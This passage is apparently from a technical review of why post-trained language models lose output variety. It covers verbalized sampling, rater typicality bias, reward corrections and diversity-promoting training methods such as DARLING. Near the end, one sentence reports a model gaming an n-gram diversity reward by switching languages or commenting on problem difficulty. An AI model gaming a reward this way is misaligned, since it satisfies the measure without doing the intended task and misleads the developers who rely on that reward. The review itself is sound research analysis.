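Because the two companies take different approaches, comparing their next few model releases can help show how much stated goals shape style. If they do shape it, Claude's default manner should remain distinctive while GPT's varies more from user to user. If ratings dominate wherever the goals don't apply, the two assistants' default answers to users who express no preference should grow more alike.

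## Does asking a model for several answers with probabilities restore variety?

Asking a model for several answers in one reply restores much of the variety that post-training hides. For jokes and factual questions, nearly all of the gain comes from asking for a list. Adding a probability to each answer helps mainly with poems and stories. The method takes more compute and can lower quality, and the model still repeats its most common answers unless something tracks what it has already produced.

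### How verbalized sampling works

Zhang and colleagues propose a method they call verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of one joke. With their published prompt, the user asks the model to write five possible responses, give each a numeric probability, and sample at random from the full distribution. Anyone who needs a single answer can then draw one using the stated probabilities as weights, so a joke with a probability of 0.4 should come up in 40% of draws.

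The baselines for verbalized sampling are direct prompting, which asks for one answer in a fresh conversation each time, and a plain list, which asks for several answers without probabilities. Verbalized sampling has two variants. In one, the model reasons step by step before writing the list. In the other, the user keeps asking for five more answers in the same conversation, so the model can see its earlier ones.

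The prompt can also set a threshold, such as "the probability of each response is less than 0.10", to push the model toward less common answers. On writing tasks, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally gave more varied answers as the threshold fell from 1 to 0.001. On factual questions with many right answers, the gains in variety were largest around 0.1. Accuracy fell as the threshold dropped, and below 0.01 the models often returned nothing.

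### Why a collapsed model might still describe a spread

The argument for the method starts from an extreme assumption, that the trained model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. That reply is whatever the base model found most probable, so a different kind of request can collapse to a more useful reply. Take the earlier example of four equally good answers, which the base model gives with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1:

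| Request | The reply, every time | Chance of each answer after a draw |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | A | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Plain list | A, B, C, D | 25% each |
| List with probabilities | A 0.4, B 0.3, C 0.2, D 0.1 | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% |

The model is equally collapsed in all three rows, but in the last one a random draw outside the model reproduces the base model's spread. Zhang and colleagues also show that if every stated probability is within some margin of the true one, every answer's chance of being drawn is within the same margin. A model that wrote 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 would be wrong by at most ten percentage points on any answer.

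The proof shows that such a list could represent the base model's distribution, but not that a trained model will write one. It assumes that the list includes every possible answer and that the probabilities are accurate. Nobody can list every coffee joke, and a fully collapsed model would write the same five each time a user asked. If raters' preference for familiar answers shapes a model's single answers, it could shape the model's lists too, and the most probable list of coffee jokes presumably contains the best-known ones.

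### Are the stated probabilities accurate?

In the main check, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 list every possible answer to "Name a US state" with a probability for each, and averaged ten runs. They then measured the KL divergence between the averaged probabilities and their counts of state names in RedPajama. Asking for probabilities this way, called verbalized sampling, came closest to the counts, with a divergence of 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.12 for Claude. A plain list, which in effect gives every state the same weight, scored 0.44 with both models. Direct prompting scored about 15 and 16, probably because its 500 separate answers left out most states.

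This shows that the models can estimate roughly how much people write about each state, but the experiment didn't measure whether they can report how likely their own base model is to give each answer. Anyone who knows which states are large and famous could write similar numbers. Zhang and colleagues call the test a proof of concept on a simple task.

For longer text, the stated numbers can't be literal probabilities. If each token lowers the log probability by about 1, a particular 200-token story has a probability of around 10<sup>−87</sup>. When a model writes 0.08 beside a story, the number can at most represent something looser, such as how common that kind of story is.

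The method also seems to work however the number is defined. The researchers tried seven definitions, including a percentage, a confidence score and perplexity. All of them increased variety, and none had a significant overall advantage. If the gain came from accurate probabilities, the definition should have mattered more. A simpler explanation is that a request for likelihoods implies that some answers are less obvious than others, so the model includes a few of those.

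The threshold probably works the same way, as an instruction to be unusual. Weak models may not be able to follow it. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked a small model for improbable stories, and it did not produce them.

In most of the tests, the researchers did not use the stated probabilities to choose answers. For the writing tasks, for example, they collected 30 responses to each prompt and measured the variety of the whole set. They did use the probabilities to draw replies in a simulation based on real conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. Models played the person being persuaded in 200 conversations, writing several candidate replies at each turn.

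The researchers compared simulated and real donations with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Averaged over nine models, the gap was 0.39 with direct prompting and 0.29 with a plain list. It fell to 0.25 when the model wrote five candidates and the researchers drew one according to the model's stated probabilities, and to 0.20 when the model chose how many candidates to write and the researchers drew one with equal chances. The last two methods also differ in how the number of candidates was set, but these results don't suggest that using the probabilities improved the draw. A small Llama model fine-tuned on the real conversations did better than either, at 0.12.

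Verbalized sampling matched the overall distribution of donations better than it matched individual donations. The average difference between the simulated and real donation in the same conversation fell only slightly, from 0.65 with direct prompting to 0.63 with verbalized sampling.

### How much does a plain list already give?

The paper's main result is that verbalized sampling makes creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct prompting does. The table averages the paper's results across models. Semantic diversity runs from 0 to 100. In the human ratings, 1 means that two responses are very similar and 4 means very dissimilar. Coverage is the percentage of a question's valid answers that a model produced in 100 tries, for questions with at least 20 right answers. The last column shows how much of verbalized sampling's gain over direct prompting the plain list already provides.

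| Measure | Direct | Plain list | Verbalized sampling | Share of gain from a plain list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, semantic diversity | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 66% |
| Stories, semantic diversity | 22.3 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 59% |
| Jokes, semantic diversity | 30.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 85% |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 | 35% |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 | 6% |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 | 93% |
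| Factual questions, coverage | 10 | 64 | 67 | 95% |

Asking for a list helps because the model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context. When one model was asked for a joke about cars five separate times, it gave the same joke about a fork in the road every time. Few models would write that joke five times in a single list. To give more varied answers in a list, the model only has to avoid repeating itself, not recover the base model's distribution.

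Probabilities add more variety for poems and stories, and people noticed the difference there. But the human study was small. For each kind of writing, the researchers used one model, ten topics and 30 pairs of responses per method, and a single person judged most of the pairs. The raters scored only how different two responses were, not which they preferred. Some models also gained no variety from the probabilities. On poems, for example, OpenAI's o3 was slightly more varied with a plain list (26.8) than with verbalized sampling (26.0).

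A test on mathematics, which relied on neither embeddings nor raters, showed that varied problems were useful for training. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 competition problems by each method, then fine-tuned three small models on worked solutions to them. Before this training, the small models averaged 32.8% on three math benchmarks. The average fell to 30.6% after training on problems requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with plain lists, 36.1% with verbalized sampling, and 37.5% with the variant that kept asking for more problems in the same conversation.

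In the Tülu 3 experiment, the model's poems after DPO had 23.8% of the base model's diversity with direct prompting and 66.8% with verbalized sampling. The share with verbalized sampling was already about two-thirds after supervised fine-tuning and stayed there through the end of training. Preference optimization therefore halved the variety of the model's ordinary answers but barely reduced the variety it could produce when asked for several answers with probabilities.

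The comparison with the base model is imperfect. Five poems written in one response differ partly because the model writes each one to be unlike the others, while the base model's poems are sampled independently. Similar scores could therefore reflect quite different kinds of variety.

### What other researchers found

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) independently tested the method on questions with many valid answers and found that it did about as well as, or worse than, a prompt asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid answers when simply asked for all of them, 87.2% when also asked for probabilities, and 77.6% with Zhang and colleagues' original prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% with the plain request, 93.8% with probabilities added, and 89.3% with the original prompt. These results mostly agree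 with those of Zhang and colleagues, who had also found little advantage over asking for a plain list on such questions.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* tests newer models, including GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V4 Flash. It analyzes 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. It measures repetition as the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name. The average was 7.3% under ordinary prompting.

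In the study, the model first writes a story with placeholders for the names. It then proposes five sets of names with a probability for each, and a program draws one set. This cut the chance of a repeated name by 89%, to 0.8%. The placeholders alone don't explain the result, because when models filled them in without proposing several sets, Elara was still the most common name for 8 of 19 models. But the study didn't test several sets without probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities added anything beyond the list itself.

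Even after this cut, a model can keep its favorite. Over a run of 209 stories, Elara remained the most common name in the output of Qwen 3.5 9B, at 9% to 12% of all characters. Each request starts afresh, so the program keeps drawing from the same skewed list. The study's remedy is a running count of the names a model has used, which changes the chance of drawing set *i* to

$$P(i) = \frac{\hat{p}_i \, e^{-\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j \hat{p}_j \, e^{-\lambda s_j}}$$

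Here *p̂<sub>i</sub>* is the stated probability, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the combined share of earlier characters who have the names in the set, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 this is ordinary verbalized sampling. Suppose two sets each have a stated probability of 0.5, but the names in one account for 20% of earlier characters and the names in the other are new. With λ at 10, the chance of drawing the overused set falls from 50% to 12%. A stricter version that rejects any name above a 2% share cut repetition by 95%.

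The study also tested banning each model's 20 most common names. The total chance of a repeated name fell to about 1.6%, but the models developed new favorites. Gemma, for example, used Hemlock 44 times. Models also invented more names, and the share of English names that appear in US birth records fell from 52% to 20%, compared with 43% under verbalized sampling. The study's term for this is the balloon effect, because squeezing the distribution in one place makes it bulge in another.

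More varied names did not reliably make better or more varied stories. Three readers compared 44 pairs of stories and did not significantly favor the new method over ordinary prompting, either for its names or for its creativity. In most of the experiments, the models had to include five pictured or listed objects in each story. Without those objects, the stories were more alike, however the models chose the names.

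### Rewording the request and changing the sampler

A prompt can also ask for something unusual without asking for a list. Schaeffer and colleagues also gave their 15 models five rewordings of the request for a metaphor. One added the word "creative", another cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. Each rewording produced more diverse embeddings than the plain request in 80% to 92% of comparisons. For one model, the poet prompt raised the effective rank, the number of dimensions over which its responses spread, from 17 to 29.

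The count of distinct ideas rose much less. When a language model labeled the main idea in each response, the effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0 under the strongest prompts, though the increase was not statistically significant. The most common idea fell from 48% of the responses that the labeler could classify to about 35%. But the share of responses that it couldn't classify roughly doubled, which makes both figures hard to interpret. The researchers didn't check whether quality declined.

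The rewordings increased variety within each model more than they increased differences between models. The average positions of the 15 models moved apart by some measures but not by others. If every provider adopted the poet prompt, each assistant's metaphors might become more varied without the assistants becoming very different from one another.

An instruction to avoid clichés can also fail. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, telling models to avoid clichéd names made repetition slightly worse in 13 of 20 models, though the average change could have been due to chance. For one combination of model and language, the same instruction increased the share of stories with the most common opening from 32.5% to 53.8%. These findings don't contradict Schaeffer's result, because a set of metaphors can spread out in embedding space while a particular name or phrase remains just as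 common.

Decoding methods change how the program picks each next token and leave the prompt alone. One, min-p sampling, excludes any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's. Jiang and colleagues tried it in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that responses stayed very similar, and concluded that developers need to fix the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampler's failure is weak evidence about other remedies. They also cite a reanalysis that found no advantage for min-p over standard samplers in diversity or quality, using human ratings that min-p's own developers had collected.

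Zhang and colleagues report that a higher min-p setting increased variety in two open models, which is odd because a higher setting excludes more tokens. They also found that verbalized sampling balanced variety and quality better than asking for a plain list at the same sampler settings, and that users can combine it with temperature and other decoding methods.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists several other prompting and decoding remedies, including prompting in several languages. String Seed of Thought, another prompting method on the list, uses random strings as a source of randomness. Like verbalized sampling, it addresses models' inability to choose at random, but it doesn't require the model to estimate probabilities. The antislop sampler, another decoding tool, blocks overused phrases and has the model try again. It needs access to token probabilities, which many commercial services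 don't provide.

### Can prompting undo a loss that training caused?

Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changes at the time of answering can't by themselves restore the variety lost in Olmo 3. The results for verbalized sampling don't necessarily contradict this, because the two groups measured different things. Karouzos and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, left the request the same and compared separate responses, whereas Zhang and colleagues changed the request and measured the variety of answers within a single response.

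A model can therefore give a narrow range of answers to ordinary requests and still be able to produce many others. The Tülu 3 results fit this description, since a different prompt nearly tripled the variety of the model's poems after DPO. Some of the loss may still be permanent, because no prompt in the experiment restored the last third of the base model's diversity. *PRISM* (2026) cites Karouzos and colleagues for the milder claim that post-training data and learned weights can shape the loss, "not only decoding choices", which is compatible with all of these results.

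The Tülu 3 figures suggest that preference optimization mostly changes which answer comes first. If so, prompting can reverse much of the harm from biased raters. The variety lost during supervised fine-tuning looks harder to recover by prompting, and raters' choices between responses play no direct part in that stage. These results come from one model family and one kind of writing, so they need repeating on others.

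### Costs, and who would use it

Someone who wants one story has to pay for five and wait for all of them. Zhang and colleagues' comparisons don't count this extra money and time, because they hold the total number of responses constant and use every one. Asking for longer lists increases variety further but lowers quality. The character-name method generates less extra text by listing only the names, but it still uses 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary story. Listing premises or outlines and then writing out just one would be a similar compromise.

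Quality can fall even when the model is asked for only five answers. An AI judge's score for poems dropped from 61.1 to 56.5 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 48.7 to 41.5 for Llama 3.1 70B, while o3 stayed at 77.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to less capable models struggling with a complicated prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, because the full-size GPT-4.1's score also dropped, from 68.6 to 63.7. Asking the model to reason first, or asking it for more answers in the same conversation, raised quality above direct prompting for several of the larger models.

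They also report that larger models gain more variety. On poems with the standard prompt, this is true of Gemini but not of GPT. Diversity rose by 14.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by 4.6 for GPT-4.1 and 6.4 for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 did gain much more than GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned first.

The more serious limit is that ordinary users won't write such prompts. Most people who ask for a coffee joke want one joke, and have no reason to suspect that everyone else is getting the same one. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that providers could add the instructions themselves, by setting a system prompt or rewriting requests before the model sees them. A provider could have its model write five jokes without displaying them, then show the user one drawn at random.

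The provider would then bear the extra cost for a benefit that no single user can see. It would also have to track answers across users to keep the model from repeating the same five jokes, since the name experiments show that a model keeps favoring the same answers even when each request starts afresh.

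## Can preference training be changed to keep variety?

Researchers have found changes to preference training that keep far more of a model's variety, usually with a modest loss of quality. Unlike a special prompt, these changes would reach everyone who uses the assistant. Developers can change the data they collect from raters, the reward they derive from it, or the training objective. Most tests so far used open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and measured variety within one model, so they offer little evidence on whether different companies' assistants would become less alike.

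### Showing raters answers that really differ

Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. If all four candidates for a coffee joke are the one where the coffee files a police report, raters can't choose a different joke.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, examined how much the usual candidate answers vary. They showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India everyday requests, such as travel advice or help with writing. Each person chose among a Llama model's default answer and three answers selected to express different values. In all five countries, people's choices spread widely between traditional and secular values and between security and self-expression. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, an AI judge placed nearly all of them on the side of secular values and self-expression.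 The models' range covered only 41% of people's scores.

Developers usually produce candidates by sampling independently from one or more models. On average, 15% of four-response sets sampled this way included at least one traditional answer, and 30% included at least one security-minded answer. Raising the temperature did not consistently help. The researchers then tried negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They asked one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single reply, much like the plain list in the prompting experiments. With this method, 60% of sets included at least one traditional answer, and 53% included at least one security-minded answer.

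They also tested whether better candidates change what a model learns. An AI judge picked the preferred answers according to one value at a time, and the researchers trained two Llama models on its choices by supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. With independently sampled candidates, the trained models expressed the value better than the originals in about half of the comparisons, no better than chance. Using candidates from 21 models did not help. With negatively correlated candidates from a single model, the trained models won about 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge labeled the data and graded the results, which may inflate the win rates, but this was true for every set of candidates.

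This experiment shows what a model can learn, but not that its answers become more varied. The researchers trained each model toward a single value, and a model that always gives traditional answers, or always secular ones, is still narrow. The method gives an unusual joke a chance to be chosen, but it doesn't remove typicality bias. Candidates that differ more in content probably also differ more in familiarity, so a rater who favors the familiar has a larger difference to respond to.

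Candidate selection also matters in theory. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), the DPO objective weights each comparison in proportion to how often the developer samples the two answers. If one score per answer explains all the raters' choices, these weights don't affect the best possible result, as long as every answer is sometimes sampled. If groups of raters disagree in ways that no single score can capture, answers that are sampled more often have more influence.

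### Choosing raters and recording disagreement

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used their method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. Part of it is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Balancing brings in values that a narrower group of raters would miss, but it can't cancel a preference for familiar text that those groups share. Raters trained in a craft may be better for this, since expert writers penalize clichés that lay readers tolerate. They cost more, and nobody appears to have trained the same model on expert ratings and on lay ratings to compare how varied the results are.

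For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same candidates. Anthropic's older dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings has one rater per prompt, so it doesn't show whether people would all agree on a question or split six to four. A developer who wants a model to reflect such splits needs data that records them.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, object to making raters choose a single winner. They had 20 Malaysians mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or unacceptable, with three people judging each prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two answers, and training on one winner would discard the other acceptable ones. For example, a rater could accept either 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed, as the year of the country's independence.

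The 79% is about what random ratings would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The study is therefore good evidence that people find most answers acceptable, but weak evidence that they agree about particular ones. The researchers did not train a model on the ratings.

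Asking raters whether each answer is acceptable, instead of which answer is better, could reduce typicality bias, which matters most when answers are of similar quality. If raters accept five coffee jokes and the reward model scores them equally, preference optimization leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. But these ratings don't record which of the acceptable answers is best.

### Subtracting typicality from the reward

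If typicality bias adds α log π<sub>ref</sub> to the reward, a developer could subtract an estimate of it:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(y) = r(y) - \hat{\alpha} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here α̂ is the developer's estimate of α. The sharpening exponent becomes

$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha - \hat{\alpha}}{\beta}$$

A correct estimate returns γ to 1, so training keeps the starting model's proportions among equally good answers. The table applies the correction to the earlier example of four equally good answers, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25.

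| Estimate of α | γ | Most common answer | Second | Third | Rarest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 3 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | −1 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

An estimate that is too low leaves some of the bias, while one that is twice the true value makes the rarest answer the most common. In real text, the effect could be much worse than a reordering of four answers. At a γ of 0, the starting model's probabilities no longer keep the output close to normal language, and below 0, training rewards text for being improbable.

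The coefficient of 0.57 measured in HelpSteer is per token, and the easiest mistake in correcting for it would be to overlook this. With β at 0.02, a developer who multiplied the coefficient by the total log probability of a 200-token answer would change γ from 1.14 to about −27. In the right unit, the statistical uncertainty in the estimate hardly matters for long answers, since one standard error changes γ by only about 0.02 for 200 tokens. For a one-word answer it changes γ by 3.5, so the correction is least reliable for the shortest answers, where the formula predicts the most narrowing.

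A more basic problem is that part of the measured coefficient may reflect quality, because probable text is often clearer. Subtracting all of it would then penalize clarity. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a similar problem in correcting for length. The reward model stayed biased when the correction was too weak, and a correction that was too strong removed the bias but made the model much less accurate on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. A moderate correction reduced the bias and gave the best accuracy.

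As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of subtracting an estimated typicality bias from the reward. The closest method, by He and colleagues, gives less likely responses a higher reward but doesn't estimate how much raters favor likely text. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ordinary GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On NoveltyBench, which counts how many of a model's repeated answers to a prompt differ in meaning, the average rose from 2.08 distinct answers to 3.53. The win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness scored by an AI judge, fell from 48.7% to 45.6%.

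### Correcting other biases in reward models

Researchers have had some success in correcting reward models for more visible features. Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation: they exaggerated one feature of a response, such as its length or vagueness, labeled the exaggerated version as the loser, and fine-tuned the reward model on these pairs. The reward models then disagreed with the human majority 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, with little change in overall accuracy.

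The method could be adapted to typicality by writing the same answer in stock phrases and in fresher ones. The labels would have to be chosen carefully, because reward models easily learn surface preferences. In an earlier experiment, fewer than 1% of the training pairs were enough to give a reward model a strong preference for lists. If the fresher version always won, the model might learn to reward odd wording. When the two versions are equally good, it would be safer for each to win equally often.

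*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to look for biases without choosing them in advance. A trained model generates explanations of a reward model's preferences, and the researchers pick out the features that seem unrelated to quality. They then add those features to the losing responses and retrain the reward model to still prefer the better responses. A preference for familiar wording might be hard to find this way, because familiar wording is spread across a whole response and is hard to name or insert as a single feature.

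Another approach is to change how much each existing comparison counts. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tried deleting the pairs that favored lists or bold text, but this removed 57% of their data and made the reward model worse. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) instead gave each pair a weight based on its measured effect on the model's benchmark performance. On test questions where style pointed away from the correct answer, a 9-billion-parameter reward model improved by 14.2 percentage points without losing overall accuracy. The same weights worked for smaller and larger models in the family, and partly for a Llama model. But the reweighting made the model worse on some safety questions, which the researchers traced to a small class of training pairs.

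An assistant trained with the corrected reward model might not give more varied answers, even if the reward model scores better on such tests. Even a perfect correction would only stop preference optimization from favoring familiar answers among equally good ones, and would not restore variety that supervised fine-tuning had already removed.

### Giving variety its own weight

Preference optimization can narrow a model's output even when the reward is accurate, because it amplifies small gaps between answers. Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, which replaces the KL penalty with the entropy of the model's output, *H*(π). Training then maximizes

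$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) + H(\pi)$$

and the best probabilities are

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}$$

If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, Xiao and colleagues' method makes a language model choose between any two answers in the same proportions as the raters do. If 70% of raters prefer apples to oranges, the language model recommends apples 70% of the time when it recommends one of the two. Xiao and colleagues intend the method only for questions of opinion or taste.

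Soft Preference Learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues, keeps both parts of the KL penalty but gives them separate weights. Here τ is the weight on entropy and β the weight on staying close to the starting model. Training maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) + \tau H(\pi) + \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

and the best probabilities are

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\tau}\, e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

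When τ equals β, this is ordinary preference optimization. When τ is 1 and β is 0, it is preference matching. If raters have a typicality bias of strength α, the sharpening exponent is

$$\gamma = \frac{\alpha + \beta}{\tau}$$

Setting τ to α + β therefore returns γ to 1 without changing the reward. The table compares the methods on the same four answers, with α at 0.5. The last column shows how often each model would give a flawed answer instead of a sound one if 10% of raters preferred the flawed answer and the starting model gave both equally often.

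| Method | τ | β | γ | Probabilities of the four answers | Flawed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.64, 0.27, 0.08, 0.01 | 0.02% |
| Soft Preference Learning | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.47, 0.31, 0.17, 0.06 | 1.2% |
| Soft Preference Learning | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 5% |
| Preference matching | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33, 0.28, 0.23, 0.16 | 10% |

Preference matching gives the most varied answers because it doesn't depend on the starting model's probabilities, but it reproduces the raters' typicality bias exactly. The most common answer is still twice as likely as the rarest, because 67% of these raters would choose it over the rarest. Both methods also weaken the amplification that suppresses bad answers. Subtracting the typicality term from the reward would avoid this problem, returning γ to 1 and keeping the flawed answer at 0.02%, but it requires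 a good estimate of α.

#### What happened in training

Plain preference matching worked badly on text. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote unnatural sentences, with a perplexity of 2,343, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues suggest this happened because there are so many possible responses, nearly all of them meaningless. Their reward model had not learned to score such text reliably, and without the starting model nothing else ruled it out.

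The fix was to restore the KL penalty for responses that the starting model finds improbable and keep preference matching for the rest. The divergence between a trained model's preferences and the reward model's was then measured on pairs of answers, where 0 is a perfect match. On Llama-2-7B, with β at 1, it was 2.23 after ordinary RLHF and 1.57 with the new method. On the smaller model it fell from 1.16 to 0.68.

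The results don't show that the output became more varied. In all nine settings reported for Llama-2-7B, the new method produced lower entropy than ordinary RLHF, and its responses were often about twice as long. Evidently, a model can match the reward model's odds between two given answers without producing a wide range of answers.

There is better evidence that Soft Preference Learning adds variety. Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with β at 0.1 and values of τ from 0.1, which is ordinary DPO, to 1.1. They compared the results with a DPO model sampled at higher temperatures, using three measures of diversity (meaning, viewpoint and content) and three of quality. Soft Preference Learning gave a better tradeoff than raising the temperature on all nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure, and on six it also beat every other sampling method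 they tried.

The method also helped with difficult mathematics, where a model can make many attempts. On the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts each, it solved 10% more than ordinary DPO and needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result. DPO was still best on easy and medium problems, and the more varied model was less likely to succeed on a single attempt. Quality eventually fell as τ rose, so the best settings were between ordinary training and matching raters' proportions. The method also keeps DPO's answers in the same order of probability, so the most likely answer appears less often but is still the most likely.

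*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) instead maximizes entropy alone and requires a minimum level of quality. If the minimum applies to average reward, the best probabilities are proportional to *e*<sup>λ*r*</sup>, with λ just large enough to reach that minimum. This is preference matching with an adjustable strength, so the main practical difference is that developers set a quality level instead of a weight. One version also limits how far the model can move from the starting model. The other leaves out the starting model, which could bring back the unnatural text that Xiao and colleagues encountered.

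### Rewarding answers for being different

Preference training can also favor answers that differ from the model's other answers. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing which answers are paired for DPO. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. The most unusual high-scoring answer becomes the winner, and the most ordinary low-scoring answer becomes the loser. "Unusual" can mean that the model gives the answer a low probability, that its words are rare among the answers, or that an AI judge finds it the most different. When answers are equally good, the method favors the rarer one, which is the reverse of typicality bias.

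In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model invented people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. In 10,000 attempts, the original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. On average, 24% of its names, places and jobs were unique. The share was 9% after DPO that generated new pairs during training, and 54% after training with the new method. After training with the new method, almost all of the model's answers also followed the required format, compared with fewer than half of the original model's.

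The researchers then asked the models for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. At one setting, the new method produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but its reward model score was 6.4% lower. The gain was much smaller when the original Llama model wrote full paragraphs from those words: the stories had about 15% more distinct words than those based on the DPO model's suggestions, and scored about 2% lower. All of these measures of story variety count words or letter patterns, so they don't show whether the plots became more varied. Karouzos and colleagues found that a model can use more varied wording while its stories become more alike.

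DARLING, a method from Li and colleagues, rewards differences in meaning as well as quality. During reinforcement learning, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a trained classifier identifies which of them mean essentially the same thing. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and training multiplies this score by the quality reward. If six of the eight answers are the police-report joke, each keeps two-sevenths of its quality reward. If the other two jokes also differ from each other, they keep their full quality reward. A bad but original joke still gets a low reward because its quality reward is low.

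The 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 5.28 distinct answers on NoveltyBench before this training, 2.08 after ordinary GRPO, 4.34 after Diverse Preference Optimization, and 5.49 after DARLING. The 70-billion-parameter model started at 2.95, fell to 2.31 with GRPO, and rose to 4.26 with DARLING. When asked four times where to shop for a leather wallet, the original larger model answered Amazon every time, while the DARLING version suggested three different brands. The larger model had already been trained as an assistant, so directly rewarding different answers can restore some variety that earlier training suppressed, which methods that only preserve the starting model's proportions can't do.

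AI judges also preferred DARLING's answers on most tests. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 55.2%, compared with 48.7% for GRPO, and it led on creative writing. On a set of harder prompts, it scored 31.1% and GRPO scored 33.9%, a difference within the margin of error. On competition mathematics, DARLING's success rate on single attempts was 2 to 4 percentage points higher than GRPO's, and its chance of at least one success in 128 attempts was 8 to 10 points higher. The method needs several answers per prompt and a classifier, and mathematics required training a separate classifier.

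Replacing the classifier with a count of unusual four-word sequences worked less well. The number of distinct answers fell to 3.59, although general quality held up. In mathematics, single-attempt accuracy fell slightly below GRPO's, because the model often earned the diversity reward superficially, by switching languages or commenting on the problem's difficulty.

Another test by Li and colleagues supports the idea that training reduces variety when it exaggerates small differences in reward. Standard GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, so the reward gaps between nearly tied answers become as large as those in a group where one answer is clearly better. Removing this step raised the number of distinct answers from 3.35 to 5.49 with DARLING's reward, but only from 2.08 to 2.28 with the quality reward alone.

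### Fine-tuning on many answers

All of these methods work during preference optimization, but in Olmo 3 the largest single loss of variety occurred during supervised fine-tuning. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) changes that stage. Each training example describes a task and then lists, in random order, many answers from the same source, such as one person's survey responses or poems in a particular form. The model learns to predict each answer from the description and the answers before it. For the first answer it has only the description, so it predicts best when its probabilities match the distribution of real answers.

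The researchers built these examples from more than 40 sources and trained base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They tested how well each model adjusted its predictions to new information, such as one person's earlier answers. The companies' own assistants were often worse at this than their base models, with significantly lower accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and higher accuracy in seven. Spectrum-tuned models usually matched their base models on free text and predicted multiple-choice answers better in 14 of 15 comparisons.

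The resulting models are not chat assistants, because they are trained on task descriptions, inputs and outputs instead of conversations. To build an assistant, a developer would have to combine this method with ordinary assistant training, and ordinary DPO afterward could remove much of the variety, as it did in Olmo 3's Instruct line.

### Would companies' assistants become less alike?

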